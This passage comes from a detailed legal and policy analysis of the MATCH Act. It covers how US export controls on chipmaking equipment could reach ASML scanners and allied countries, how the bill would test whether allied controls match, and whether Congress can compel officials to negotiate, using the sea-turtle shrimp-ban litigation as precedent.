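The better reading is that officials must look at the licences an ally grants as well as the text of its rules. They certify that allies "have implemented" controls, and the practical effect of a licence requirement depends on how often the government refuses applications. The substitute mentions licensing "practices" only in its clause on reimposing controls, which might suggest that the drafters deliberately left practice out of the initial certification. But it would be strange to certify an ally for a rule on paper and then penalise it for the way it had applied that rule all along.

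That clause has a larger gap. In both House texts and S. 4281, officials must reimpose controls only if they had earlier lifted or modified them. If the Netherlands matched before the deadline, officials would have had nothing to lift. The Netherlands could then relax its licensing a year later without obliging officials to act. BIS could still use its ordinary powers, and officials could no longer truthfully sign the certification in their annual report.

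No official has yet applied the test to an ally, so the answers in the four cases below are interpretations of the bill's wording.

### An ally that requires licences but usually grants them

Suppose the Dutch government keeps its present rule for older immersion scanners, judges each application on its merits and approves most of them. Its controls would not count as matching under the substitute, because there is no presumption of denial and the scanners would still be delivered. They would fall further short of the introduced text and S. 4281, which require a policy of denial.

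A harder case is a government that writes a presumption of denial into its rules but approves most applications. On paper it has adopted what the substitute describes, so it doesn't need to show that its controls have the same practical effect. Officials could refuse the certificate only by finding that a presumption that rarely leads to a refusal is not the government's "policy". The text allows that finding but doesn't clearly require it.

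Approval rates would be poor evidence of whether an ally's controls match. Companies seldom apply when they expect a refusal, and Dutch exporters can file a trial application to find out whether they would get a licence. A strict government might therefore approve most of the few formal applications it received. Deliveries would be a better measure, since scanners are large, expensive and few enough to count. But the substitute gives American officials no power to demand an ally's licensing files.

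The Dutch could also point to American practice. BIS approved far more of one toolmaker's applications to supply SMIC and its restricted affiliates than it denied. If matching means having the same effect as American controls do in practice, an ally might claim similar leeway. The comparison is weak, because those approvals very likely excluded the most advanced equipment. The benchmark for the certificate is also the controls defined in the bill, regardless of how BIS has handled applications.

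### An ally that stops servicing but keeps selling to older factories

Amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion article against the bill, describes a hypothetical offer from the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten. His government would stop servicing the most capable scanners at several advanced Chinese plants, share intelligence about buyers and let Washington verify compliance. In return, it would keep case-by-case licensing for a defined set of older factories. The article concedes that the bill "might permit" the offer if it passes the test.

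It probably doesn't count as matching under the substitute. Halting all servicing at those plants goes further than the substitute's licence requirement. But the halt covers only "several" of the listed plants, and servicing scanners elsewhere in China would need a licence too. The sales are a bigger problem. If the older factories are buying immersion scanners, the countrywide control applies to those sales whatever chips the factories make, and case-by-case licensing is weaker than a presumption of denial.

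If a fab is buying only unlisted machines, whether an ally must refuse the sale depends on who owns the fab. An older Hua Hong fab is not a listed factory under the substitute, so the Dutch could keep supplying it. The status of an older SMIC fab is uncertain, because the substitute lists any facility of SMIC "that is restricted" by American rules on buyers or uses, and those words could describe either the company or the particular fab. Under the introduced text and S. 4281, both fabs are listed, and the ally would have to refuse them everything. The Office of Senator Ricketts (2026) described the result for such companies as "cutting off all foreign exports, servicing, and technical support".

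The extra strictness on servicing does not make up for the leniency on sales, because the certificate requires both the controls on machines and the controls on factories, with no provision for offsetting one with the other. There is a case for allowing the trade, since a scanner that nobody maintains eventually stops printing chips, and losing working machines might hurt SMIC more than losing new ones. But officials who accepted it would have to measure effect by China's chip output, which is the weaker reading.

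Amuse on X also says, without naming a source, that the White House asked congressional staff to exempt the production of older chips. Narrowing the bill this way could make the sales half of Jetten's hypothetical offer acceptable.

### An ally that controls machines but not components

An ally that controls only complete machines fails under the substitute for every listed component. The definition of a listed machine includes "a component therefor", and officials must assess optics, lasers and light sources in particular. The ally could hardly claim that its controls have the same practical effect, because spare parts keep installed scanners running and Chinese toolmakers such as SMEE need components for their own machines. SMEE's factories are themselves listed, so the ally would also have to apply a presumption of denial to almost anything it shipped there.

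It is less clear how many components the list must include. At a minimum, it covers parts that "are incorporated into" equipment, where a licence with a presumption of denial is already required, but the wording could apply that requirement to either the machine or the parts. If it applies to the machine, every bolt in an EUV scanner is on the list, whereas if it applies to the parts, the list includes only those that some government already controls.

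Including components also increases the number of countries that must match. A supplier ally is any friendly country that produces listed equipment, which by definition includes components. If officials listed scanner optics, Germany would become a supplier ally because Carl Zeiss SMT makes them there. The House certificate is all or nothing, so if Germany's controls on mirrors didn't match, that could prevent officials from signing it even after the Netherlands and Japan had done everything required.

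The certificate in S. 4281 refers to "all semiconductor manufacturing equipment" and mistakenly omits the word "covered", which ties the phrase to the bill's definition. Read literally, the certificate would require an ally to control every chipmaking machine, however old, but perhaps no components.

### A Korean or Taiwanese factory in China

The countrywide control in the substitute excludes exports to a factory that existed when the bill became law and "remains owned and operated" by a foreign company. The company and its ultimate parent must both be headquartered outside the countries of concern. The definition of China includes Hong Kong and Macau but not Taiwan, so Taiwanese and Korean owners both qualify. The same exemption keeps these plants off the list of factories that make advanced chips. So the Dutch government could let ASML sell an immersion scanner to an existing Korean-owned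 memory plant in China and still match the American controls.

The exemption ends if the owner sells the plant to a Chinese company, and plants built after enactment don't qualify. The substitute doesn't specify whether a new production hall beside an old one is part of the existing factory, or whether a plant still counts as foreign-owned if a Chinese partner holds a minority stake. S. 4281 is less strict on new plants in one respect, because it lists advanced fabs only if their owner, operator or ultimate parent is from a country of concern. A new Korean fab could therefore buy unlisted machines, though not listed ones. But under both S. 4281 and the introduced text, a plant could lose its protection if its owner had a joint research agreement with a Chinese toolmaker.

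The definition of a countrywide control covers exports, reexports, transfers within a country and servicing, but the exemption mentions only "exports". If the exemption is read literally, a Korean plant could buy a scanner from ASML without falling under the control, but ASML would need a licence to repair it. The introduced text and S. 4281 would set a policy of refusing that licence. The drafters are very unlikely to have meant to allow the sale but block repairs, so officials would probably extend the exemption to servicing.

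### The ban on using the waiver to accept weaker controls

Section 3(h) of the substitute restricts the waiver of the allies' deadline. The Secretary of Commerce may not use the waiver in a way that would "result in or allow" allied controls without the same practical effect as American ones, or that would harm the technology leadership of American companies relative to allied ones. The June amendment keeps this restriction, but the introduced text and S. 4281 contain nothing similar.

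Taken literally, the ban would make the waiver useless. Officials need extra time only when an ally has not yet matched American controls, and any extension lets that mismatch continue. A more sensible reading is that officials may give an ally time to finish its controls but may not treat the waiver as approval of weaker ones. Amuse on X reads it roughly this way. On that reading the ban adds little, since the waiver only moves a date and could not approve anything anyway.

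The conditions for the waiver leave less room for compromise. Officials must certify that an ally is moving towards controls "fully-aligned with, or more stringent than" those that Washington would otherwise extend, which include a flat prohibition on shipments to listed factories. A Dutch government drafting only a presumption of denial would be on its way to passing the test for matching controls, but arguably would not qualify for more time to finish.

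### Section 4 and unilateral controls

Section 4 of the substitute is a rule of construction, a provision on how to interpret the rest of a statute. Under it, nothing in the Act directs officials to enact "unilateral controls" where any supplier ally's controls "do not have the same practical effect as United States controls". The three readings here are analysis of the wording, not the published view of a court or legal commentator.

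On the narrowest reading, section 4 protects American toolmakers from facing a restriction alone. Officials would still have to extend American controls to an ally that had not matched them, after which Lam and Tokyo Electron would face the same rules. This reading could delay the controls, however, because BIS might argue that it does not have to tighten the rules for Lam until the rules for Tokyo Electron are ready, and the House texts set no date for those.

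A broader reading would suspend the duty to tighten American controls for as long as any ally held out. One reluctant government could then delay new restrictions on Applied Materials, Lam and KLA. The duty to extend controls abroad would remain, but there would be fewer new American controls to extend. This reading conflicts with the day-240 deadline for updated American rules, which has no exception for when an ally holds out.

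The third reading would turn the bill's central duty into a choice. The United States would be acting alone if it extended its controls to Dutch machines because Dutch controls did not have the same practical effect. If that makes the extension a unilateral control, then under section 4 the Act would not direct officials to impose it, though they would keep whatever power they already had under other law.

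Ordinary usage somewhat supports this last reading. The Ricketts press release describes the extension in the Senate bill as Commerce acting "unilaterally", and the House bill as introduced required an annual summary of "unilateral actions" taken to close gaps with allies. But Baumgartner's substitute added section 4 and changed that phrase to "export control actions", which suggests he no longer thought of the extension as unilateral. Courts are also reluctant to read one clause of a law so that it cancels another, and the substitute provides that the Secretary "shall" impose the controls.

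The narrow reading is therefore the most likely, though an administration that didn't want to act could cite either of the others. The June amendment repeats section 4 unchanged. S. 4281 avoids the problem because its rule of construction preserves only the powers Commerce already has under the 2018 law.

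## How American law reaches machines made abroad

An immersion scanner that ASML assembles in Veldhoven, in the Netherlands, and ships to Shanghai never enters the United States. To restrict the sale, BIS needs another connection to the United States, which can be American technology used to make the scanner, American parts inside it, Americans who help to sell or repair it, or an earlier breach of American rules. The Export Administration Regulations, which contain BIS's controls, have rules for each.

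Whether American law reaches a foreign-made machine depends heavily on the details of the sale. Suppose ASML sells a newer immersion scanner for $60 million to a Chinese fab that makes advanced chips and is on the Entity List. The light source comes from Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in San Diego. The control boards use chips that a Californian company designed and a Taiwanese fab made. Parts that would need an American licence to go to China account for 10% of the scanner's value. Dutch engineers from ASML will service it. The price and percentage are invented.

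Whether the regulations cover an item is a separate question from whether a particular shipment of it needs a licence. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, a foreign-made item can be under American jurisdiction and still need no licence. Scanners shipped from the Netherlands today are usually in this position.

### One chip is enough

The foreign direct product rule covers certain goods made abroad directly from American technology or software. It also covers goods from a foreign factory if a "major component" of that factory is a product of American technology. A major component is any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. A chip from a Taiwanese fab that uses an American etching machine can therefore be under American jurisdiction even if the chip contains nothing American.

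In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* extended the controls on chipmaking equipment to foreign machines that contain something made by such a factory. In the invented sale, the whole scanner falls under American jurisdiction because its control board contains a chip made in Taiwan with the help of an American etcher.

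BIS presumes that any chip was made with American tools, because its supply-chain study found them so widely used in chip factories. Under the rule, a single chip in a machine of a covered type is a "red flag" that the seller must resolve before shipping. Tom's Hardware reports that virtually every advanced chipmaking tool relies on some American intellectual property, for example in its measuring systems or process-control software. Replacing the Cymer light source with a Japanese one would not take the scanner out of American jurisdiction.

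The December 2024 rule restricts equipment based on its destination and the parties involved. Section 734.9(k) covers the most advanced equipment, including newer immersion scanners, if the seller knows it is going to China or another country in the same restricted group. Section 734.9(e)(3) covers a wider range of equipment, including older immersion scanners, if one of the parties is marked "Footnote 5" on the Entity List. According to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024), BIS gave that mark to nine of the 140 entities it added to the list that month and to seven existing entries.

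### Counting American parts

The de minimis rule is based on the share of a foreign-made machine's value that comes from controlled American content, meaning parts, software or technology that would need a licence to go to the same destination by themselves. For China, the ordinary threshold in section 734.4 is 25%. The hypothetical scanner is below that threshold because controlled American content makes up 10% of its value.

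For some equipment BIS has set the threshold at zero. The December 2024 rule does this for machines that contain an American-made chip, again with one provision for destinations and another for Footnote 5 buyers. The Taiwanese-made chips in the example would not normally count, even though a Californian company designed them, because they are foreign products. They bring the scanner under American jurisdiction only through the foreign direct product rule. (Tom's Hardware explains "de minimis" as a matter of customs duties, which is a different rule with the same name.)

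Another zero threshold applies to older immersion scanners that a Chinese fab will use to make advanced processors. It does not apply if the exporting country has put the machine on its own control list. Japan listed these machines in July 2023 and the Netherlands in September 2024. The Dutch listing probably explains why ASML then applied to The Hague instead of Washington for licences for these models.

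### The exemption for allies

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) claimed jurisdiction over almost every modern foreign chipmaking machine of the types it listed, then exempted most of the countries that make them. A machine covered by the rule's destination provision needs no American licence if the exporter is in one of 33 listed countries and has no Chinese headquarters or parent company. The Netherlands, Japan and Germany are on the list, while South Korea and Taiwan are not. BIS explained that the governments on the list belong to multilateral export control groups and can control key equipment themselves, though they do not have to do so to keep the exemption.

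Some Entity List entries require a licence for everything under American jurisdiction, which still includes the exempt scanner. Taken literally, they might require a licence for it despite the exemption. BIS probably did not intend that, since it explained that even the stricter Footnote 5 rule "does not generally apply" to the exempt countries.

A country that is not on the list can still avoid the countrywide licence requirement if it has "equivalent" controls. BIS defines "equivalent" more precisely than the MATCH Act defines "same practical effect". The machine must be on the country's control list, and the country must apply "the same license review policy". A Dutch policy of judging applications case by case would fail that test wherever BIS presumes denial. But the definition does not address how many applications a government may approve in practice, so using it in the MATCH Act would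 not have settled the bill's hardest case.

The exemption does not fully cover older immersion scanners. If the buyer has a Footnote 5 designation, a Dutch company needs an American licence to ship one from a country outside a group of close American partners, or to transfer one within China. ASML's Chinese subsidiary would need a licence from BIS to resell a used NXT:1980i to a fab with that designation, although the parent company could ship the same model from Veldhoven with only a Dutch licence.

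The rule also makes an allowance for sellers outside the exemption. If an American toolmaker needs a licence to ship a foreign-made machine to a Footnote 5 company, BIS will generally judge the application case by case where an exempt foreign machine does the same job. BIS thus anticipated backfilling and can let the American company compete for the sale. It expected the whole package, which also restricted advanced memory chips, to add only 75 licence applications a year.

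The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) amended and clarified the rule in January 2025. The exemptions seem to have survived, since Timewell (2026), a Japanese company's guide to the regulations, reported on 4 October 2026 that both equipment rules still exempted Japan. Older versions of the foreign direct product rule have no such exemption. They cover buyers with a Footnote 1 or Footnote 4 mark on the Entity List, but they apply to a foreign machine only if the machine itself is made with American technology or tools; containing a chip is not enough.

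The April 2026 substitute from the U.S. House of Representatives lists removing exemptions as one way to extend American controls. In the hypothetical sale, BIS could do this simply by deleting the Netherlands from the list of exempt countries. ASML would then need an American licence to ship a newer immersion scanner to almost any Chinese buyer.

Deleting the Netherlands from the list would do much less to control exports of older scanners. The Netherlands would then be in the same position as South Korea is now, a close partner that is not on the list. Its exporters would need an American licence for an older immersion scanner only if the buyer had a Footnote 5 mark and the Netherlands had no equivalent control. The substitute calls for countrywide controls on those scanners and a ban on shipments to listed factories, so BIS would also have to write new rules.

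### The light source and the spare part

An American-made part can remain under American jurisdiction after it leaves the country, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Direct Product Rules* page. Suppose ASML keeps a spare Cymer light source in Veldhoven and sends it to the Chinese fab when the old one wears out. ASML would generally need an American licence, because it is re-exporting an American product to a company on the Entity List. The exemption for the Netherlands does not apply, because it covers foreign-made items.

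American law can be stricter about a replacement laser than about a complete scanner, because a new scanner with the same laser built in counts as a Dutch product and benefits from the exemption. This helps explain why ASML sought American licences for some items bound for its Chinese repair subsidiaries.

A part already in China may also need a licence. American rules treat a change of user or use within a country as a transfer, which, like an export, can require a licence. Moving the laser from a Shanghai warehouse to this fab would be a transfer if the laser had been in general stock or intended for another customer, but not if ASML had shipped it to the warehouse for this fab.

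BIS can also control what buyers do with American components. Section 744.23 already requires a licence for many American parts that a Chinese-owned company will use to develop or make chipmaking equipment, even if another company first builds them into a foreign product. Cymer therefore cannot freely supply SMEE, but the section does not stop it from supplying ASML, a Dutch company.

The House substitute suggests extending this approach to allied toolmakers. BIS could let Cymer ship lasers to ASML in Veldhoven only on condition that ASML did not put them in scanners for listed Chinese factories. This would not require the United States to claim jurisdiction over the finished scanner, and BIS could enforce it by stopping deliveries from San Diego. But it would work only as long as ASML needed the American part.

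### The service visit

A Dutch engineer who adjusts the scanner with his own tools exports nothing, so the rules on goods do not apply to his work. American law can apply if he brings an American spare part, a controlled manual or American software. Under the December 2024 rule, a software key that renews the fab's right to use a program needs a licence if the program does, even if BIS imposed that requirement after the fab bought the program.

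The engineer's nationality could also matter, because Section 744.6 restricts what "U.S. persons" anywhere may do to support Chinese chipmaking. One paragraph of the section covers advanced equipment that is not otherwise under American jurisdiction, "regardless of end use or end user". It probably does not cover the invented scanner, whose chips already bring it under American jurisdiction. The section also exempts many Americans who work for companies based in allied countries, so ASML might gain no legal advantage by replacing an American engineer with a Dutch one.

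General Prohibition 10 bars anyone from dealing in an item under American jurisdiction while knowing of a violation connected with it. Dealing includes selling, transporting, storing, using and servicing. If a Chinese company bought a scanner for a fab that made older chips, then moved it to an advanced fab without the required licence, a Dutch engineer who knew this could break American law by repairing it. BIS's 2024 guidance also treats a request to service a machine as a red flag if the machine's licence history is uncertain or if someone has altered it for more advanced work.

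The House substitute directs BIS to require a licence for all servicing in listed factories, "including by clarifying" General Prohibition 10. That prohibition depends on a violation, so a clarification could cover machines with a suspicious history, but a scanner that ASML delivered lawfully in 2022 involves no violation. BIS could rely little on its existing powers to cover such a scanner, because the 2018 export control law (50 U.S.C. 4812) lets it control goods no matter who holds them, but activities only when Americans carry them out. A rule on ordinary repairs by Dutch engineers would therefore have to rest mainly on the new authority in the MATCH Act.

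BIS can also tell a company, in an "is-informed" letter, that particular transactions need a licence. The company can then no longer claim that it did not know what the product was for or who would use it. A letter cannot by itself bring a machine under American jurisdiction, so ASML's lawyers would still need to know which of the other rules BIS was relying on.

The table applies these rules to the invented fab, assuming it has a Footnote 5 mark and is on the bill's list of factories. The last column assumes that controls have been extended under the House substitute to the country the item ships from.

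| Transaction | American position today | After an extension of controls |
|---|---|---|
| ASML ships a newer scanner from the Netherlands | No licence, because the Netherlands is exempt | Prohibited |
| ASML's Chinese subsidiary resells an NXT:1980i to the fab | Licence | Prohibited |
| ASML sends the fab a spare Cymer light source | Licence | Prohibited |
| A Japanese company ships its own light source from Japan | Normally no licence | Prohibited |
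| A Dutch engineer calibrates a lawfully delivered scanner without American parts or software | No licence | Licence |
| The engineer repairs a scanner knowing that the fab obtained it illegally | Barred unless BIS permits it | Barred unless BIS permits it |

### What Washington could enforce

The existing penalties for export violations apply (50 U.S.C. 4819). A deliberate violation can bring a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. Without a criminal trial, BIS can also impose a civil fine of up to about $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For the hypothetical $60 million scanner, the maximum civil fine would be $120 million.

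The United States can collect a fine more easily from ASML than from most foreign companies, because ASML has factories, employees and customers there. BIS can also bar a company from receiving American goods, a sanction ChinaTalk lists alongside fines and the seizure of assets. That would cut ASML off from its own subsidiary's lasers, which it needs for the scanners it sells all over the world. ASML earns most of its revenue outside China, so it has far more to lose there than in China.

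But cutting ASML off would also hurt the United States, because American chipmakers need its scanners, especially the EUV machines. So a threat to stop ASML's whole business over a single disputed repair would be hard to believe. Threats to refuse particular licences or fine particular sales would be more credible. ASML would probably comply with a clear American order unless Dutch or European law forbade it.

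Smaller firms are harder to reach. A Chinese subcontractor that repairs scanners in Wuxi may have no American customers, bank accounts or staff. BIS could put the firm on the Entity List and try to cut off its American supplies, but would have difficulty collecting a fine or arresting its engineers. BIS might not learn about the repair, since ASML's staff would no longer be at the fab to see it.

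### Staff, stocks and substitutes

Most of the people who maintain foreign machines in China are local staff, who would still be there if controls were extended. ChinaTalk expects Chinese fabs to recruit them at higher salaries if ASML and Tokyo Electron have to leave. For some specialised repairs, however, ASML sends engineers from the Netherlands or elsewhere. A ban would be most effective on those repairs and on software and technical support that only the manufacturer can provide.

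Parts already in China present a similar problem. BIS can require a licence before an American-made laser moves from a warehouse there to a new user, but inspectors in Washington cannot monitor the warehouse. Buyers who foresee a ban can also stock up on parts. Stockpiles of parts that seldom wear out and can be stored for years would last longest.

ChinaTalk also describes a trade in unauthorised parts that other companies make from leaked designs. For light sources, it names Beijing RSLaser as a possible Chinese replacement for Cymer and Japan's Gigaphoton. It does not report how many lasers RSLaser can make or how well they would work in an ASML scanner.

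ChinaTalk finds the bill too vague to show whether Cymer and Gigaphoton could still deliver lasers if ASML could no longer work on the machines. The House substitute is clearer for listed factories. Its ban would cover a Cymer laser as an American product. It would also cover a Gigaphoton laser if the laser contained a chip presumed to be made with American tools and came from a country facing an extension. But ChinaTalk thinks the administration would most likely keep to the status quo and enforce only the minimum.

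Allied toolmakers might respond by designing American parts out of their machines. ASML, for example, could replace Cymer's lasers with light sources from Gigaphoton, a company outside the United States that already supplies them for ASML scanners. Switching would free ASML from any condition BIS attached to Cymer's lasers, but the foreign direct product rule would still cover the scanner because it would still contain chips.

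To escape that rule, ASML would need chips from factories that use none of the American tools the rule covers, and BIS presumes that no such factories exist. Such a factory would need substitutes for Applied Materials, Lam and KLA tools at every step from making the wafer to testing the finished chip. Tokyo Electron could supply some of them, but KLA's inspection machines would be harder to replace. ASML would then have to redesign and test its electronics with the new chips, or prove to BIS for each chip it used that the presumption was wrong.

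There is little direct evidence on how long it would take to replace American parts and tools. ChinaTalk names alternative suppliers but gives no timetable. The closest comparison is China's effort to replace foreign machines. By 2023, Chinese toolmakers had won only a small share of their home market, mostly outside lithography. Allied companies would start with better technology, but they have much less reason to try while their countries are exempt. A second source for a laser might therefore be available quickly, while a supply of chips made without American tools would probably take many years. Over the five years that the House bill would be in force, replacement is more likely to weaken controls on individual parts than to take whole scanners out of American jurisdiction.

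## Whether Congress can order officials to negotiate with allies

The House versions of the MATCH Act order officials to ask the Netherlands and other supplier allies for matching controls, and to restrict those countries' exports under American law if they do not adopt them. Congress probably cannot compel a president to negotiate, but it has broad power over trade, and the bill relies mostly on that power.

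Lawyers seem to have published little by early December 2026 on whether Congress can order officials to negotiate with allies. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that a statutory requirement makes the threat of unilateral controls credible, and ChinaTalk writes that the bill "compels the executive branch", but both are policy arguments. Lawfare discusses the contest between Congress and the president over export policy, but in connection with the AI Overwatch Act. The constitutional answer has to come from older disputes, especially one about shrimp and sea turtles.

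### Whether diplomacy belongs to the president alone

The argument against the duty to negotiate is that only the president conducts diplomacy for the United States. On this view, a law that orders officials to open talks and specifies what they must ask for directs diplomacy, so the president may ignore it or treat it as advice.

The Constitution does not explicitly put the president in charge of diplomacy. It lets him make treaties and appoint ambassadors with the Senate's consent, and receive foreign ambassadors. *Congressionally Mandated Notice Period for Withdrawing from the Open Skies Treaty* (2020), an opinion by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, collects the historical support for the broader claim that diplomacy belongs to the president. It quotes Thomas Jefferson, who in 1793 called the president "the only channel of communication" with foreign nations, and John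 Marshall, who in 1800 called him the nation's "sole organ" in its external relations.

But being the only person who may speak for the country doesn't make the president the only one who may decide what it asks for. Marshall was defending President John Adams's decision to hand a sailor over to Britain under a treaty, and in the same speech he accepted that Congress could prescribe how the executive carried out such a treaty.

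The Supreme Court repeated Marshall's phrase in *United States v. Curtiss-Wright* (1936) and added that Congress was "powerless to invade" the field of negotiation. Congress had authorised Franklin Roosevelt to ban arms sales to Bolivia and Paraguay, which were at war, and he had done so. A company accused of selling machine guns to Bolivia argued that Congress had handed over too much of its power. Nobody had ordered the president to negotiate, and the Court could have rejected the company's argument without mentioning negotiation. The case is at least as useful to defenders of the MATCH Act as to its critics, because the ban rested on a decision by Congress to restrict trade.

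*Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015) gives the president firmer support on a narrower point. A 2002 law let Americans born in Jerusalem have "Israel" recorded as their place of birth in their passports, although the executive branch did not recognise any country's sovereignty over the city. The Court struck the law down because the president alone decides which foreign governments and territorial claims to recognise, and the law forced him to contradict himself in an official document. The majority also wrote that he has "the sole power to negotiate treaties". But it declined to adopt the wider account of presidential power in *Curtiss-Wright*, and it listed the regulation of foreign commerce among Congress's powers.

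A duty to seek Dutch controls could produce a similar contradiction. If a president had promised the Dutch government not to interfere with its export licensing, American diplomats would have to make a request that he opposed. The duty would make little difference if he already wanted the controls.

Defenders of the bill might reply that it barely directs diplomacy. The U.S. House of Representatives substitute of 20 April 2026 places the duty on the head of BIS and the Secretary of State, not on the president. It requires no treaty or concession, and one serious conversation with each ally might satisfy it. In the conversation with the Dutch, American officials could spend much of the time explaining how American law would affect Dutch exports on day 240.

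The Office of Legal Counsel rejected the point about subordinates in 2020. The law it was considering also placed duties on two cabinet secretaries, and the office reasoned that a president who must make sure his subordinates obey the law is in effect bound as well. It also quoted its own 2011 opinion that the president has exclusive authority over the "time, scope, and objectives" of negotiations. The House substitute sets all three by requiring talks to start on enactment, cover the listed machines and factories, and aim at countrywide controls.

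Congress does set negotiating aims elsewhere. Under "fast-track" trade laws, it promises a quick vote on a trade agreement if the president meets conditions such as consulting Congress during the talks. The Justice Department accepts reasonable conditions of this kind, because a president can negotiate without meeting them and give up the quick vote. The duty to engage with allies in the House bill involves no such exchange. The 2018 export control law's general instruction to seek allied cooperation is a closer precedent, but it has no date or list of demands.

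The objection to the duty to negotiate is strong under the executive branch's own doctrine and somewhat weaker under the Supreme Court's. The Court has never struck down a law merely because it told officials to open talks. Amendment 6585 largely avoids the problem because it only recommends talks.

### Congress's power over exports

The duty to extend controls is much easier for Congress to justify. The Constitution gives Congress the power "to regulate Commerce with foreign Nations" and gives the president no equivalent power. BIS gets its authority to write export rules from the 2018 law. In December 2025, Donald Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China in exchange for a payment to the government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). Congress granted the licensing discretion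 behind such a decision and can remove it by changing "may" to "shall".

*Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952) shows why this difference matters. Harry Truman had seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so. Courts still rely on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. Jackson wrote that a president is strongest when Congress has authorised his action and weakest when he acts against a statute, where he can win only if the power is his alone.

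A president would have a weaker argument for refusing to extend export controls to Dutch scanners than for refusing to negotiate with the Dutch government, because he can claim exclusive power over diplomacy but not over exports. Most trade restrictions put pressure on some foreign government, so Congress would have little power left over foreign commerce if he could treat the extension as diplomacy because it gives an ally an ultimatum. The Office of Legal Counsel acknowledged in 2020 that Congress has significant powers over foreign trade and that using them may permissibly affect foreign relations.

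The part of the bill that reaches abroad faces a harder objection. The Constitution gives Congress power to regulate commerce *with* foreign nations, but when ASML sells a scanner from Veldhoven to Shanghai, the trade is between two foreign countries. Congress's authority is clearest when it restricts an American laser, because it can set conditions on what leaves the United States. Its authority is weaker when the scanner's only American connection is a Taiwanese chip made with an American etching machine. Congress would have to argue that its controls on American equipment would fail unless it could also regulate such sales.

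A president would have reason to be careful about raising this objection, because BIS's current rules on foreign-made machines rest on the same power of Congress, delegated through the 2018 law. If Congress cannot regulate those machines, BIS generally cannot either, even when the president wants it to. A court that ruled against the MATCH Act on this ground would also put years of existing controls in doubt.

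The Supreme Court's February 2026 ruling in *Learning Resources v. Trump* helps Congress a little. The justices held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 does not authorise the president to impose tariffs, which Trump had made a central tool of his dealings with other countries. *Foreign Commerce Power*, an article in the California Law Review, counts 23 executive orders, four memoranda and three proclamations that adjusted tariff rates, and calls this use of tariffs a striking departure from the constitutional design.

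The Court based its tariff ruling on what one statute allowed. The ruling did not concern export licences or a duty to negotiate, and it did not settle the argument about diplomacy. But the administration had defended the tariffs as leverage in foreign negotiations, and the Court still required authority from Congress. That makes it harder to argue that a president's role in diplomacy lets him override a trade rule Congress has written.

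### The shrimp ban

Congress combined a duty to negotiate with a trade restriction in section 609 of a 1989 appropriations act. Sea turtles drown when shrimp nets trap them, so American regulations of 1987 required shrimp boats to use turtle excluder devices, which let the turtles escape. Congress wanted foreign fleets to take similar precautions, and it ordered the Secretary of State to "initiate negotiations as soon as possible" with countries whose fleets threatened the turtles. Starting on 1 May 1991, it also banned imports of shrimp caught with methods that harmed turtles, unless the president certified the country that had caught the shrimp.

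The Earth Island Institute, an environmental group, and Todd Steiner, who ran its turtle project, sued the Secretaries of State and Commerce. They complained that the government had not opened the negotiations, had certified countries improperly and had not banned shrimp that it should have. A federal trial court dismissed the whole case, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the dismissal in *Earth Island Institute v. Christopher* (1993).

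The judges held that the duty to negotiate "violates the separation of powers", relying on the president's power to make treaties and on the *Curtiss-Wright* passage about negotiation. Earth Island had argued that it was only asking the court to interpret a statute, as courts had done in earlier disputes over whaling rules and trade agreements. The judges answered that those cases had not involved a law directing the executive to negotiate. They said they could decide whether officials had followed the law on foreign trade, but could not order the Secretary of State to start talks.

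The ruling has weaknesses. The court described section 609 as an order to "negotiate and enter into treaties", although an official can begin talks without reaching an agreement. It also said that the duty was unconstitutional and that no federal court could hear the claim. If no court could hear it, the judges arguably had no reason to decide whether the duty was constitutional.

The Ninth Circuit's comparison with *Japan Whaling Association v. American Cetacean Society* (1986) was also incomplete. In that case, the Supreme Court considered whether the Secretary of Commerce had to certify Japan for undermining limits on whaling. The Ninth Circuit noted that certification did not oblige the president to do anything. That was true under one of the laws involved, but another, the Packwood amendment, required the Secretary of State to cut a certified country's fishing rights in American waters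 by at least half. The Supreme Court decided the case without treating this automatic penalty as an intrusion on diplomacy. The case is a useful precedent for the MATCH Act, which would also attach a mandatory consequence to an official finding about a foreign government.

Later courts have nonetheless cited the 1993 decision for its main holding. Go Syfert's *Earth Island Inst. v. Christopher*, an online index of cases citing the decision, lists a 2001 trade court ruling that cites it for the rule that courts cannot enforce a duty to initiate discussions with foreign nations. In a 2017 case about a different law, the Ninth Circuit described the sea-turtle statute as one it had held unconstitutional. The Ninth Circuit's decisions do not bind courts outside the western states.

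The courts treated the import ban differently. The Ninth Circuit ruled that only the Court of International Trade, a specialised federal court in New York, could hear claims about an embargo on imports. Earth Island took its complaint to that court, which accepted jurisdiction in *Earth Island Institute v. Christopher* and refused the government's request to dismiss part of the case.

The government had been enforcing the ban only in the wider Caribbean and western Atlantic. In 1995, the U.S. Court of International Trade ruled that the law applied worldwide and gave officials five months to begin complying. The court required the government to follow the statute even though the ban would affect relations with many more countries.

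Officials kept some freedom in how they applied the statute. In a later case, an environmental group argued that the statute required a stricter rule than the State Department's regulations, which barred shrimp from boats without turtle excluder devices. An appeals court accepted the department's reading as permissible, according to *Turtle Island Restoration Network v. Evans*, a U.S. Department of Justice brief that asked the Supreme Court to let the decision stand.

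### The two laws compared

The House substitute follows the design of section 609 closely, but it restricts a different kind of trade.

| | Section 609 (1989) | House substitute (20 April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to negotiate | Secretary of State "shall" initiate talks "as soon as possible" | Head of BIS and Secretary of State "shall immediately engage diplomatically" |
| What they must seek | Treaties and other agreements to protect turtles | Allied export controls, with or without an agreement |
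| Report to Congress | Within a year: countries involved, results of the talks, measures each country has taken | Within 120 days: state of the talks, steps agreed, countries that have not complied |
| Trade restriction | Ban on certain shrimp imports from 1 May 1991 | American controls on exports from allied countries after day 240 |
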